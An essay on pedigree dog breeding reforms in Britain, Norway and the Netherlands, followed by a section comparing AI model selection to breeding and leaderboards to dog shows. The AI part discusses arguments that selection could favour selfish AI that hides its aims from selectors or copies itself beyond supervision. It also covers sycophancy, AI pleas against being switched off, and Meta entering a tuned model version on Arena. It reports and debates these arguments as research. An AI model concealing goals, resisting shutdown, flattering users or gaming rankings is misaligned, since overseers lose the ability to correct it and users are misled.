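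Some breeders value the breed as an inheritance. The Croatian club regards the Dalmatian as a national breed whose history deserves respect, and Brčić-Kostić argued that the breed could not have existed without its deafness and uric acid. People may reasonably value a breed's history, but crossing is part of that history. Powell says that until the mid-twentieth century breeders could generally register the descendants of a cross as purebred after three generations of backcrossing, when an expected 1/16 of their ancestry still came from outside the breed. Proschowsky and colleagues say breeders created the golden retriever by crossing a yellow wavy-coated retriever with a spaniel, a setter, a Labrador and a bloodhound. Under the older rule, Schaible's dogs would have qualified as Dalmatians before he first applied to register them.

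## Reforms of showing and breeding in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway

The dispute over Dalmatians stayed mostly among breeders, but a wider one about pedigree dogs reached the British public in August 2008, when the BBC broadcast *Pedigree Dogs Exposed*. The documentary, by Jemima Harrison, blamed breed standards and inbreeding for widespread disease. It showed Cavalier King Charles spaniels in severe pain because their skulls were too small for their brains. The BBC then stopped televising Crufts, and the Kennel Club began revising its breed standards.

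### New standards, an inquiry and vets at the show

Several inquiries followed. Patrick Bateson, a Cambridge zoologist, led the best known for the Kennel Club and the charity Dogs Trust. In his 2010 report, he recommended an independent council to advise on breeding, better accreditation of breeders, and a campaign to teach buyers what to look for. These proposals addressed breeders and buyers more than judges.

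The club revised the standards that judges work from. The club also set up Breed Watch, through which judges and breeders report worrying changes in a breed, and ran an Assured Breeder Scheme to help buyers recognise responsible breeders. From 2012, a vet at Crufts examined the best dog of each of fifteen high-risk breeds before it could go through to the next round. Six of the fifteen failed in the first year, among them the bulldog, the Pekingese and the Clumber spaniel. The vet can overrule the judge, but only on a dog the judge has already picked, and only for signs visible on the day.

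Howe and Katamine, who reviewed the law on harmful dog breeding in 2023, conclude that voluntary measures of this kind have achieved little. They attribute this partly to the Kennel Club's position, since no single body has authority over all breeders and a club that imposes strict rules may lose the breeders it hopes to influence. They also point to demand, noting that British registrations of English bulldogs rose from 4,782 in 2012 to 15,403 in 2021. This rise is poor evidence about health, because a breed can become more popular and healthier at the same time, but it suggests that the early reforms did not drive enough bulldog buyers away from registered puppies to offset the boom.

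### A clear breathing grade and pinched nostrils

A vet who examines a resting dog can miss an obstruction that appears only when the dog needs more air. The University of Cambridge and the Kennel Club developed respiratory functional grading, which avoids this problem by including exercise. The Norwegian Kennel Club's *BOAS-gradring på Crufts* (2026) lists a breathing grade as a condition of entry to Crufts for bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs. At the 2026 show, owners of fourteen more breeds, including the Cavalier and the Pekingese, could have their dogs graded for free. The requirement changes which dogs judges can choose from and gives breeders who want to win a reason to test their dogs.

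In March 2024, a year before the organisers planned to introduce the requirement, a French bulldog called Elton won the Utility Group at Crufts. He already had the best possible breathing grade, 0. The British Veterinary Association's *BVA issues statement on French bulldog winner at Crufts* (2024) nonetheless describes vets' concerns about his "severely pinched nostrils" and poorly defined muzzle.

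Both descriptions of Elton can be true. Narrowed nostrils raise a French bulldog's odds of airway disease, but some dogs that have them breathe well. The grade shows how he breathed on the day of the test. It does not cover eyes, skin folds, spine or birth, and it gives only a rough idea of what he would pass on. If Elton mated with bitches whose breathing was average for the breed, his puppies would keep about 22% of his advantage, which is half the grade's heritability of 0.45. Breeders would choose sires better by using both the grade and the nostrils than by using the grade alone, because in this breed the genes for narrow nostrils overlap considerably with those for poor breathing.

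The Kennel Club had already answered a similar complaint in 2022, when a bulldog from Spain won at Crufts. It conceded that he might look "less moderate" than other recent winners, but said that he had passed the show's vet check and had excellent breathing scores, and that a dog's looks do not always match its health. This is a reasonable defence of one dog, since muzzle length is a poor guide to which bulldog will be ill. It does not address the worry of the BVA, whose president, Anna Judson, said that success in the show ring can make extreme features more popular with buyers who may not know the risks. How far this happens is uncertain. Most French bulldog litters have no parent with a show award, so Elton's influence would have to come more through fashion than through stud bookings.

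### The Clumber spaniel of 2026

Bruin, a four-year-old Clumber spaniel, beat more than 18,000 dogs to become Best in Show at Crufts on 8 March 2026. Webb (2026), in *Blue Cross criticises Crufts winner’s ‘extremely exaggerated features’*, reports that the animal charity Blue Cross was "saddened" by the choice. The charity said that severely drooping eyes are linked to irritation, which can lead to infection and chronic discomfort. The RSPCA, another animal charity, had criticised breeding for exaggerated features before the show.

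A breathing grade would not have helped in Bruin's case, because the concern was his eyes. The vet check should catch bad eyes, as it did with the breed's winner in 2012, and in 2022 the Kennel Club said that every Best of Breed winner had to pass it. If that rule still applied, a vet had examined Bruin and passed him. But the vet checks whether a dog shows signs of a problem that day, whereas Blue Cross was asking whether breeders should produce more dogs with such eyes. A dog can therefore pass the check and still be a bad model for breeders.

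A separate dispute concerned Bruin's handler, who had a 2001 conviction for causing unnecessary suffering to a dog. More than 15,000 people signed a petition to withdraw the prize. The Royal Kennel Club defended him, describing the offence as isolated and his later contribution to the dog world as significant. Four days after the show, the club had not replied to Vet Times about Bruin's features.

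### The Cavalier's skull, and whether judges can see the risk

The Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a harder case for vets and judges because its worst disease lies inside the skull. Nearly all Cavaliers have Chiari-like malformation. The seams between the skull bones close before the dog has finished growing, which leaves too little room for the brain, and part of it can bulge out towards the spinal cord. The Supreme Court of Norway's judgment on the breed, *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023), describes the condition as incurable and sometimes so painful that owners have to put the dog down.

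Many of these dogs also develop syringomyelia, in which cavities form in the spinal cord and can destroy nerve pathways. Affected dogs may have head pain or scratch at an itch that has no cause in the skin. Only an MRI scan, under anaesthetic, can confirm either condition, and a dog with a positive scan may never show symptoms. Cavaliers are also unusually prone to a disease that thickens and scars the heart valves. It develops with age and can lead to heart failure.

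Skull shape affects the risk of syringomyelia, which is more common in dogs with broader, shorter heads that dome at the front. The British breed club's standard describes a flat skull and a shallow stop, and an old breed handbook illustrated a deep stop and short muzzle as faults. The standard's wording has not changed, but today's Cavaliers look more like the handbook's faulty dog, according to Knowler, Gillstedt and colleagues in *Pilot study of head conformation changes over time* (2019). If judges could recognise the risky head by eye, they could reward safer dogs without paying for scans.

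The team tested this on thirteen Cavaliers. Six breed enthusiasts sorted photographs of 66 dogs into traditional, intermediate and modern heads, and the researchers picked mostly dogs on which all six agreed. Five Swedish and two British kennel club judges then examined the dogs by hand. They scored five features, such as the breadth and doming of the skull, and classed each head as moderate or exaggerated. Each dog then had an MRI scan.

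The judges' scores rose as the back of the skull got smaller relative to the rest, and this relationship accounted for 36% of the variation in the measurements. But their verdicts matched the scans in only eight of the thirteen dogs (62%). Calling every dog exaggerated would have matched just as many, because eight dogs had syringomyelia or an early sign of it.

The Swedish judges matched the scan in six of seven dogs. The British judges classed all the dogs they saw as moderate and matched the scan in one of five. Knowler and colleagues suggest that the British judges may have come to regard exaggerated heads as normal, as some owners do with snoring. With so few dogs, and different dogs in each country, the difference could also be chance. The study gives some reason to train judges and test them again on a larger group, but it does not show that they can select against the disease.

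### The Norwegian lawsuit

In Norway, an animal welfare group asked the courts, rather than show judges and breeders, to decide whether two breeds could be bred. After a dog show in 2018, the Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals complained to the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, which inspected several breeders but took no action. The society then sued the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders, arguing that breeding any Cavalier or English bulldog broke section 25 of the Animal Welfare Act, which prohibits breeding that passes on genes harmful to an animal's physical or mental functions.

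The Oslo District Court agreed about both breeds in January 2022. That November the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on Cavaliers but allowed bulldog breeding. The Supreme Court reached the same result on 10 October 2023, deciding against Cavalier breeding by three votes to two and finding bulldog breeding lawful if breeders follow a specific programme.

The courts treated the two breeds differently mainly because breeders could do more to reduce disease in bulldogs than in Cavaliers. The Court of Appeal found it proven that 15% of Cavaliers suffered pain or other symptoms from their skull and spinal conditions. For bulldogs, it accepted that an exercise test could grade each dog's breathing and that breeders could use the result to lower the risk in the next litter. Fakti.bg's *Why Norway Banned Cavalier Breeding*, a later summary, reports that the Supreme Court's majority saw no prospect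 of significant improvement in Cavaliers in the near future. Breeders can scan Cavaliers too, but when nearly every dog has the malformation, they have few parents without it to choose from.

How strict a breathing limit should be was in dispute throughout, and it has tightened over time.

| Who set the limit | English bulldogs that may breed |
|---|---|
| Oslo District Court, January 2022 | None |
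| Norwegian Court of Appeal, November 2022 | Grades 0 and 1, possibly with one parent of grade 2 |
| Norwegian Kennel Club, from August 2023 | Grades 0 and 1 |
| Royal Kennel Club advice before 2026 | Grades 0 and 1, and grade 2 with care |
| Royal Kennel Club advice from 2026 | Grades 0 and 1 |

The clubs told the court that 80% of Norwegian bulldogs had grade 0 or 1 and that neither grade involved strain or pain. The animal protection society replied that even grade 1 means audible breathing and trouble with heat.

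The clubs also argued that a judgment against them would be pointless because they had no influence on breeding. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their defence, which relied on their own breeding rules: compulsory MRI scans for Cavaliers, a minimum breeding age of three, and a ban on breeding from dogs that are ill. The society called the clubs "crucial premise providers" for breeds and their standards, and their rules support that description, at least for registered dogs. The clubs also said that 92% of Cavaliers examined before breeding had no heart murmur, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the valve disease usually appears later in life.

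In the Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred*, the club's chair, Nils-Erik Haagenrud, said that the bulldog ruling would change nothing in practice because the club's breeders already used the required tests. If so, the judgment matters mainly to people who breed bulldogs without those tests. Haagenrud was disappointed by the ruling on Cavaliers. Breeders had scanned almost a hundred in the past year, with results he described as better than those of the breed internationally. He objected that courts lack the expertise to decide which dogs may breed. After the appeal ruling, the British Kennel Club argued that blanket bans "fail to distinguish between good and bad breeding". By contrast, a Norwegian professor said in Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* that the court was wrong to let bulldog breeding continue.

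### The Dutch limit on short muzzles

The Netherlands regulates body shape directly. A 2014 law prohibits breeding pets in ways that harm the parents or their offspring, and since 2020 inspectors have applied it to short-skulled dogs using six criteria, most of them externally visible. The best known is the craniofacial ratio. A dog with a ratio below 0.3 is rated red and may not be bred. A ratio from 0.3 up to 0.5 is amber, which is acceptable for a transitional period, and 0.5 or more is green. Packer and colleagues found no airway disease in dogs that would have met the green limit.

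Howe and Katamine report that the scheme gives breeders two or three generations to reach green, after which outcrossing would probably become compulsory. No pug could reach even amber, so the authorities temporarily relaxed the limit for one of the two parents. The rule changes what breeders choose, whatever judges or buyers prefer, and outcrossing is the only practical way for pug breeders to comply in full.

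Muzzle length is easy to regulate because it does not depend on the dog's condition on the day. But the measurement error that concerned Liu and colleagues matters much more when the measurement determines whether a mating is legal. The limit will also exclude some dogs that breathe well. Its defenders can argue that it guards against eye disease too, and that a moderate shape gives some protection against problems no inspector has tested for.

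Two or three generations of dogs take roughly a decade, so it will be some years before anyone can fairly measure the rule's effect on muzzles.

### Fifty-one pugs and ninety-nine crosses

The Dutch rule leads to crossbreeding, and there is now some evidence of its effects. In *A solution right under our nose?*, Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) compared 51 pugs with 51 Jugs (pug crossed with Jack Russell terrier) and 48 Puggles (pug crossed with beagle). One vet examined all 150 dogs in Britain in 2024, and their owners answered questions on health, behaviour and attachment.

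| | Pugs | Jugs | Puggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average craniofacial ratio | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Breathing grade 0 | none | all 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Inward-turning eyelids | 10 dogs | 2 dogs | 1 dog |
| Median vet costs per month | £41.67 | £9.65 | £10.17 |
| Median purchase price | £1,075 | £500 | £600 |
| Owner rates quality of life "excellent" | 58.8% | 92.2% | 81.2% |

Youens and colleagues left three pugs out of the breathing comparison because they had already had airway surgery. Of the other 48, half had grade 2 or 3 and would not meet the Royal Kennel Club's 2026 breeding advice. In the club's official tests, Ilska and colleagues had found that 20% of pugs had those grades. Youens and colleagues recruited their pugs mostly through social media, and 35% had Kennel Club papers. The higher rate in their study supports the suspicion that the official tests attract healthier dogs, though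 different assessors may also have graded differently.

Owners gave up very little by choosing a cross. Pugs, Jugs and Puggles did not differ significantly in excitability, aggression, fear or separation anxiety, and owners of all three felt about equally close to their dogs. Pugs were harder to train. Puggles were less attached to their owners than the other two, and their owners were the most likely to say their dog behaved worse than expected. The crosses also had health problems. Over a third of the Puggles were severely overweight, and both beagles and pugs are prone to obesity. All the groups had dental problems, though the types differed.

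The vet could see which dogs were pugs, and the study's funders included the RSPCA and Blue Cross, which both campaign against extreme breeding. Neither fact is likely to explain the gap between none of 48 and 98 of 99. It is less certain that the gain would last, because more than half of the crosses were first-generation. If pugs, like bulldogs, carry two copies of the SMOC2 insertion that shortens the face, and beagles carry none, every first-generation Puggle has one copy. A quarter of the puppies from two of these Puggles would inherit two copies. Breeders would have to keep selecting for longer muzzles to maintain the gain, and Youens and colleagues call for long-term monitoring.

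The Dutch limits look stricter than necessary as a rule about breathing alone. All but one of the crosses had clear breathing, yet if their ratios follow a bell curve, about one in six would be rated red and only one in twenty green.

Buyers paid about twice as much for a pug as for a cross and then spent around four times as much on vet bills. Only 27.5% of pug owners said the bills were higher than expected, so Youens and colleagues doubt that warnings about cost would put many people off.

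### What the law can reach in Britain, Europe and the United States

Britain has no law aimed at every breeder of dogs with harmful body shapes. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 prohibits causing an animal unnecessary suffering, but Howe and Katamine point out that it does not cover animals before birth, so it does not protect future puppies when their parents are mated. Lawyers in the Legal Advisory Group on Extreme Conformations in Dogs therefore apply the Act to the parent instead. A female with grade 2 or 3 airway obstruction already struggles to breathe, and pregnancy makes it harder, so in their view anyone who breeds from her risks prosecution for the suffering this causes her. The argument is weaker for a stud dog, because mating burdens him much less.

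Licensed breeders may not keep a dog for breeding if its body shape or health could reasonably be expected to harm it or its puppies. In England they can meet the minimum standard without health screening, while Scotland requires tests and extra care with the riskiest breeds. Breeders need a licence only if they trade commercially or have three or more litters in a year, so most British puppies are born outside the scheme. In November 2025, European Union negotiators provisionally agreed common welfare rules for dogs and cats, including limits on breeding for extreme body shapes.

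In the United States, the animal rights group PETA tried to change the standards themselves by suing the American Kennel Club in 2025. It asked a New York court to stop the club from using its standards for French bulldogs, bulldogs, pugs, dachshunds and Chinese shar-peis. According to Oliver's *Why Is PETA Suing the Largest Breed Registry?*, the group argues that the standards require deformities, and that the club profits from them because it earned nearly $38 million in registration fees in 2023. The club replied that its standards reflect "decades of collaboration with veterinary experts and breeders", and that it has given over $40 million to its canine health charity since 1995, which averages about $1.3 million a year.

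The court never weighed these arguments. According to AP's *Judge tosses PETA's lawsuit against the American Kennel Club* (2026), Judge David Cohen dismissed the case in April because the law PETA relied on is for people under an organisation's authority, such as union members, and PETA is not under the club's. In Norway, an outside society had been allowed to sue under a statute that dealt with breeding itself. Even a win for PETA might have changed French bulldogs very little, if American breeders take as little notice of shows as British ones do.

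### Buyers who can go elsewhere

Rules that bind only registered breeders don't cover a large share of dogs. Around half of Norwegian dogs are registered with the Norwegian Kennel Club, and perhaps a third of British dogs with the Royal Kennel Club. A breeder who finds Crufts' breathing test too much trouble can skip the show and still sell every puppy, and those puppies don't appear in registration figures.

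National bans apply to unregistered breeders but not to breeders abroad. Norwegians may still own, sell and import Cavaliers, and breeders may cross them with other breeds if they can show that the dogs are suitable. A family that wants a purebred Cavalier can buy one abroad, perhaps one whose parents were never scanned. If Norwegian Cavaliers were healthier than average, as their kennel club claims, each such purchase replaces a better-tested dog with a worse-tested one. In 2023 the Dutch government was considering a ban on keeping and showing animals with harmful features, which would also mean banning their import and trade.

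Imports do not necessarily cancel the benefit of a ban. Some families will choose another breed when the nearest litter is abroad, so fewer Cavaliers will be born at risk of the disease. Comparing Norwegian import and microchip records from before and after October 2023 would show how many families made each choice.

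## Is AI development a kind of breeding?

The Dutch limit on short muzzles and the Norwegian ruling on Cavaliers both changed who decides which dogs breed. People also decide which AI models succeed. A model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that developers train on large amounts of data. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have compared the selection of models to animal breeding, and they disagree about whether the comparison is reassuring.

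### Darwin's two kinds of selection

Charles Darwin opened *The Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic animals and plants because breeders had visibly changed some of them within a lifetime. One of the two kinds of selection he distinguished was methodical selection, in which a breeder chooses parents to reach a definite aim. The breeder Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any feather on a pigeon in three years but needed six for the head and beak.

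In unconscious selection, people breed from the best animals they have without intending to change the breed. Darwin's example was a man who keeps pointers and wants good dogs. Centuries of such choices would change the breed anyway. Darwin believed that the King Charles spaniel had changed a great deal in this way since the king's reign. He also described two flocks of Leicester sheep whose owners had bred them purely from the same stock for over fifty years. The flocks came to look like different varieties, though neither owner had intended this.

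Darwin warned that nobody can recognise such slow changes unless someone measured or drew the animals long before. He wrote that either kind of selection adapts domestic breeds to "man's use or fancy" and not to their own good.

Both kinds of selection affect AI models. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is selecting methodically. A customer who pays for the chatbot they like best is more like the pointer owner, because the money helps the developer build the next model along the same lines. Researchers select too. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) identifies their design intuitions, peer review and choice of benchmarks (standard tests) as the pressures that decide which basic designs survive.

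### Does selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people's choices will protect them less than they expect. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. None of these conditions requires genes or living things, and AI models meet all three, since models differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some gain far more customers and imitators than others.

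Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent, a program that pursues goals with little supervision, never to break the law, while another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks adds that a product can spread merely by appearing useful.

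One objection to calling AI development natural selection is that people choose AI models deliberately, as breeders choose dogs. Hendrycks rejects this in an appendix, arguing that a company that chose a more scrupulous but less competitive agent would lose business to one that did not, so competition largely determines the choice. He therefore sees nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection already.

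In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's prediction, because domestic dogs meet them just as wild animals do. Selfishness tends to evolve when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Under domestication, people choose, and they can favour the opposite traits. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or refusing to breed from them. By this test, AI models are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates.

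Boudry and Friederich do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since an army that selected AI models for lethality would also be domesticating them. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous in the way he describes if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Human control may weaken gradually before that happens. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) says that AI systems already play a substantial part in designing their successors, and predicts that people will decide which systems receive computing power "at least initially".

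The two sides mainly disagree about how much freedom competition leaves to the people who do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely and have become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and courts punish failures. Security lapses exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Competition among dog breeders has not produced the same pressure for safety, because plane crashes are widely reported but many owners of French bulldogs think laboured breathing is normal. Whether competition makes AI safer depends largely on whether users can recognise the harm.

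Hendrycks also argues that a selfish and sufficiently aware AI system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that he assumes the selfishness he is supposed to explain. For selection to create selfishness, they say, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever noticing and correcting it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

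The history of dog breeds gives some reason to take the possibility seriously, since judges seem to have got used to increasingly extreme faces and skulls. But the judges rewarded the exaggeration, whereas AI developers would presumably look for selfishness in order to remove it.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks offered no formal model. Such models now exist, but they have not settled the argument. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the type of AI that multiplies fastest eventually takes over, but this can take many human generations if that type starts rare or has only a small advantage. Good behaviour in the early years would then be weak evidence of what behaviour selection will eventually favour. The model of self-designing AI leaves out communication between AI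 systems, and its systems cannot change how they design their successors in response to what people do.

### Dogs as a reassuring example

Some writers on AI safety see dogs as evidence that training can succeed. They are responding to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare training with natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented contraception, so developers should not expect a trained model to want what they trained it for.

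The optimists reply that training is closer to selective breeding. A breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and the traits to reward, much as a developer chooses a model's training text and the behaviour to reward. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. The breeds that attack people unprovoked are mostly those bred for aggression. Developers also have an advantage over breeders, because a trained model, unlike a dog's genes, can contain a detailed representation of what people want.

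Dogs are a favourable example, however. People have domesticated very few species, and each attempt took a long time. Boudry (2025) concedes in *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, that domestication is also incomplete. After thousands of years, dogs still occasionally bite, and they resist going to the vet.

The flat-faced breeds raise a different problem. The optimists judge breeding mainly by whether dogs are friendly to people, and by that measure the pug is a great success. In the comparison with crossbreeds, pugs were no more aggressive, but none of the pugs tested had clear breathing. Breeders produced a friendly dog with an obstructed airway, and measuring its friendliness would not have revealed the disease.

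A docile AI model could likewise have a serious fault. If developers reward it for being agreeable, its answers may never threaten anyone but also never tell users they are wrong. Boudry and Friederich's argument gives a reason to doubt that human selection will produce models that seek power, but much less reason to expect models that are good for their users.

### Consumers and armies as selectors

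Cowen returned to the subject in March 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. He treats a purchase that satisfies the customer as a kind of reproduction. If a customer likes a model, its developer earns more money and produces more of what sold, and the customer buys the next version. This rewards both usefulness and sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cowen thinks both are already apparent.

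Armies also buy AI models, and Cowen expects them to value extreme obedience and effectiveness at killing. He still considers the pressures on AI "relatively benign", because the main danger of an obedient model comes from the person giving the orders. He suggests that if military models are the greatest risk, a larger consumer market might be a useful counterweight.

Fighting dogs support his worry about obedience. Breeders selected some of them to be vicious towards other animals or strangers but not towards their guardians, so the dogs' loyalty did not protect anyone else. The French bulldog is harder to reconcile with Cowen's view of consumers. If repeat purchases keep a product going, flat-faced breeds would easily survive, since most of the owners surveyed would get the same breed again. But satisfaction can differ from benefit, as it also can when a chatbot confirms a user's mistaken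 beliefs.

Cowen argues that AI has no equivalent of a mechanism in human evolution that can spread a harmful preference. A woman may prefer unfaithful men, even though this harms her, because her sons may inherit their father's habits and give her more grandchildren. But sycophancy can spread without such a mechanism, directly through the choices of the people it harms, as flat faces do in dogs.

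Selectors who depend on an animal's work, as sled drivers depended on their huskies, have more reason to notice its faults than selectors who don't. A company similarly has reason to notice an AI model's faults when its engineers work with the model every day before it decides whether to pay for it. The operator of a public leaderboard, which ranks models by test scores or votes, may never use the models for work.

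### How training differs from breeding

The comparison is weakest in how change happens. A breeder can select only among differences that already exist, which is why Dalmatian breeders could not lower uric acid without a Pointer. In training, a developer changes the model directly. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a computer measures the error in the model's output and works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

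Δw = −η × g

Here Δw is the change in a weight, g is the slope of the error (how much the error rises per unit increase in that weight), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If g is −2 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2. The method needs no parents and no population of varied individuals.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) nonetheless treats gradient descent as a strong and highly directed form of selection, because it strengthens weight patterns that reduce error and weakens others. The likeness is closer in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. The paper cites a proof that, as the learning steps become very small, one such learning process follows the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing strategies. Under that equation, strategies become more common if they earn more than the average and less common if they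 earn less.

Direct adjustment does not remove correlated responses. Suppose a developer trains behaviour X, and behaviour Y depends on some of the same weights. For a small step, Y changes by approximately:

ΔY = −η × (g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + …)

Each g is the slope of the error on X for one weight, and each y is how much Y rises per unit increase in that weight. With only two weights, g values of −2 and 1, y values of 3 and 1, and η again 0.1, ΔY is −0.1 × (−6 + 1) = +0.5. If X is winning users' approval and Y is agreeing with their mistakes, the model now agrees with their mistakes more, although nobody asked for that. The sum in brackets has much the same role as the genetic correlation between muzzle length and disease.

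Researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, an effect they call emergent misalignment. A developer can train against an unwanted side effect much faster than a breeder can breed one out, but only after someone has thought to measure it.

Copying also sets AI models apart from dogs. A stud dog passes on half his genes to each puppy, whereas a developer can copy a model exactly, faults included, for millions of users. The developer can also correct or withdraw the model for all of them, while a kennel club could not correct every living bulldog. For example, Boudry notes that companies rush to update chatbots that encourage suicide. This difference weakens the comparison considerably, because a known fault in a model need not last for generations. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights, since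 they cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

AI also has no closed registry. Companies borrow one another's methods and sometimes publish their own, so lines of descent become tangled, as Boudry and Friederich point out. A useful improvement can spread without thirty years of argument over whether the result is purebred, and AI has no close equivalent of the recessive diseases that appear when related dogs mate.

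Mixing does not guarantee variety, however. The 2026 paper on AI architectures reports a companion study in which three major language models (models trained on text) forecast the answers to 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because unexpected events cause errors for every forecaster. But users who switch models to avoid a fault may find the same fault in the next one.

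Bad selection also harms different parties in dogs and in AI. A badly bred dog suffers along with its owner. A sycophantic model harms the user it misleads, and a military model may harm people who neither bought nor used it. The argument about intermediaries still holds, since it concerns whether the selector's criterion serves the end user. But the difference may make harm from AI harder to notice, because a dog in pain may limp or gasp, while bad advice can look like good advice.

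### Whether models have welfare

Whether AI models themselves can be harmed is unsettled. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models cannot suffer, because feeling requires a vulnerable body that has to keep itself alive. He acknowledges that a growing number of observers, apparently including the biologist Richard Dawkins, suspect otherwise.

A model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence that it has them. Hendrycks notes that people are more likely to protect an AI system that produces pleas not to be switched off, whether or not it is sentient, so selection could favour pleas without sentience. Training could also remove the pleas. Boudry suggests that developers should perhaps aim to make AI as submissive as Douglas Adams's fictional cow, which recommends cuts of its own meat to diners. If models do have welfare, a lack of complaints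 would be weak evidence that they are faring well, just as a pug's quietness is weak evidence that it breathes easily.

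## AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by test score or by votes, are AI's closest equivalent to dog shows. A leaderboard selects models only if developers or customers act on its ranking, and it can harm users only if that ranking doesn't match how well the models serve them.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ranks

The best-known leaderboard based on votes is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before clicking one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name cannot influence it.

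Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that model i beats model j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = π_i ÷ (π_i + π_j)

A computer calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A ranks above C even if voters never compared the two directly. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 100-point lead means about a 64% chance, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

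### What a short vote can miss

Voters resemble users more than show judges resemble dog owners, because voters write their own prompts. But most see very little of each model. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that in Compar:IA, a similar arena run by the French government, only 15,552 of 137,293 decisive votes (11%) came after more than one exchange. The other votes were based on a single answer from each model, similar to how people in the French bulldog surveys judged a photograph.

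Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models were compared and for headings, lists, emoji and code. The figure fell to 11% when they also controlled for length and language. Correcting the ranking for formatting moved one of Mistral's large models from 3rd place to 24th. The link with bold text was weaker in longer conversations, perhaps because appearance matters less as people get to know a model. But voters chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have differed in other ways.

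None of this proves that formatting misleads anyone. Bold text may make a good answer easier to use, and the corrected ranking did not agree with outside tests of ability any better than the original did. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Other drawbacks appear only after the vote. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) points out that a vote cast after a slow answer may not reflect the follow-up questions that the wait discouraged. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes favour answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce accuracy or honesty. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but disappointed him in use. He found Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower, one of the best models for everyday work. This is one expert's impression, and a proper test would follow the same users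 for months and compare their satisfaction with changes in Arena scores. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes such a study as future research.

Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher too. Dog judges may have become more lenient, if those who examined the Cavaliers had come to see exaggerated heads as normal.

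Arena's ranking still held steady in 2024, as the stronger model of each pair kept winning the same share of votes that had a winner. This is good evidence that Arena's comparisons are consistent. But a ranking always puts some model first, even when voters think none of the answers is good enough.

### Llama 4 and the private tests

In April 2025 Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled, because the Maverick they could use seemed no better than models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". This was similar to a breeder showing one dog and selling puppies from another. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that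 Meta should have made it clearer that the version was different. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the public version, and changed their rules.

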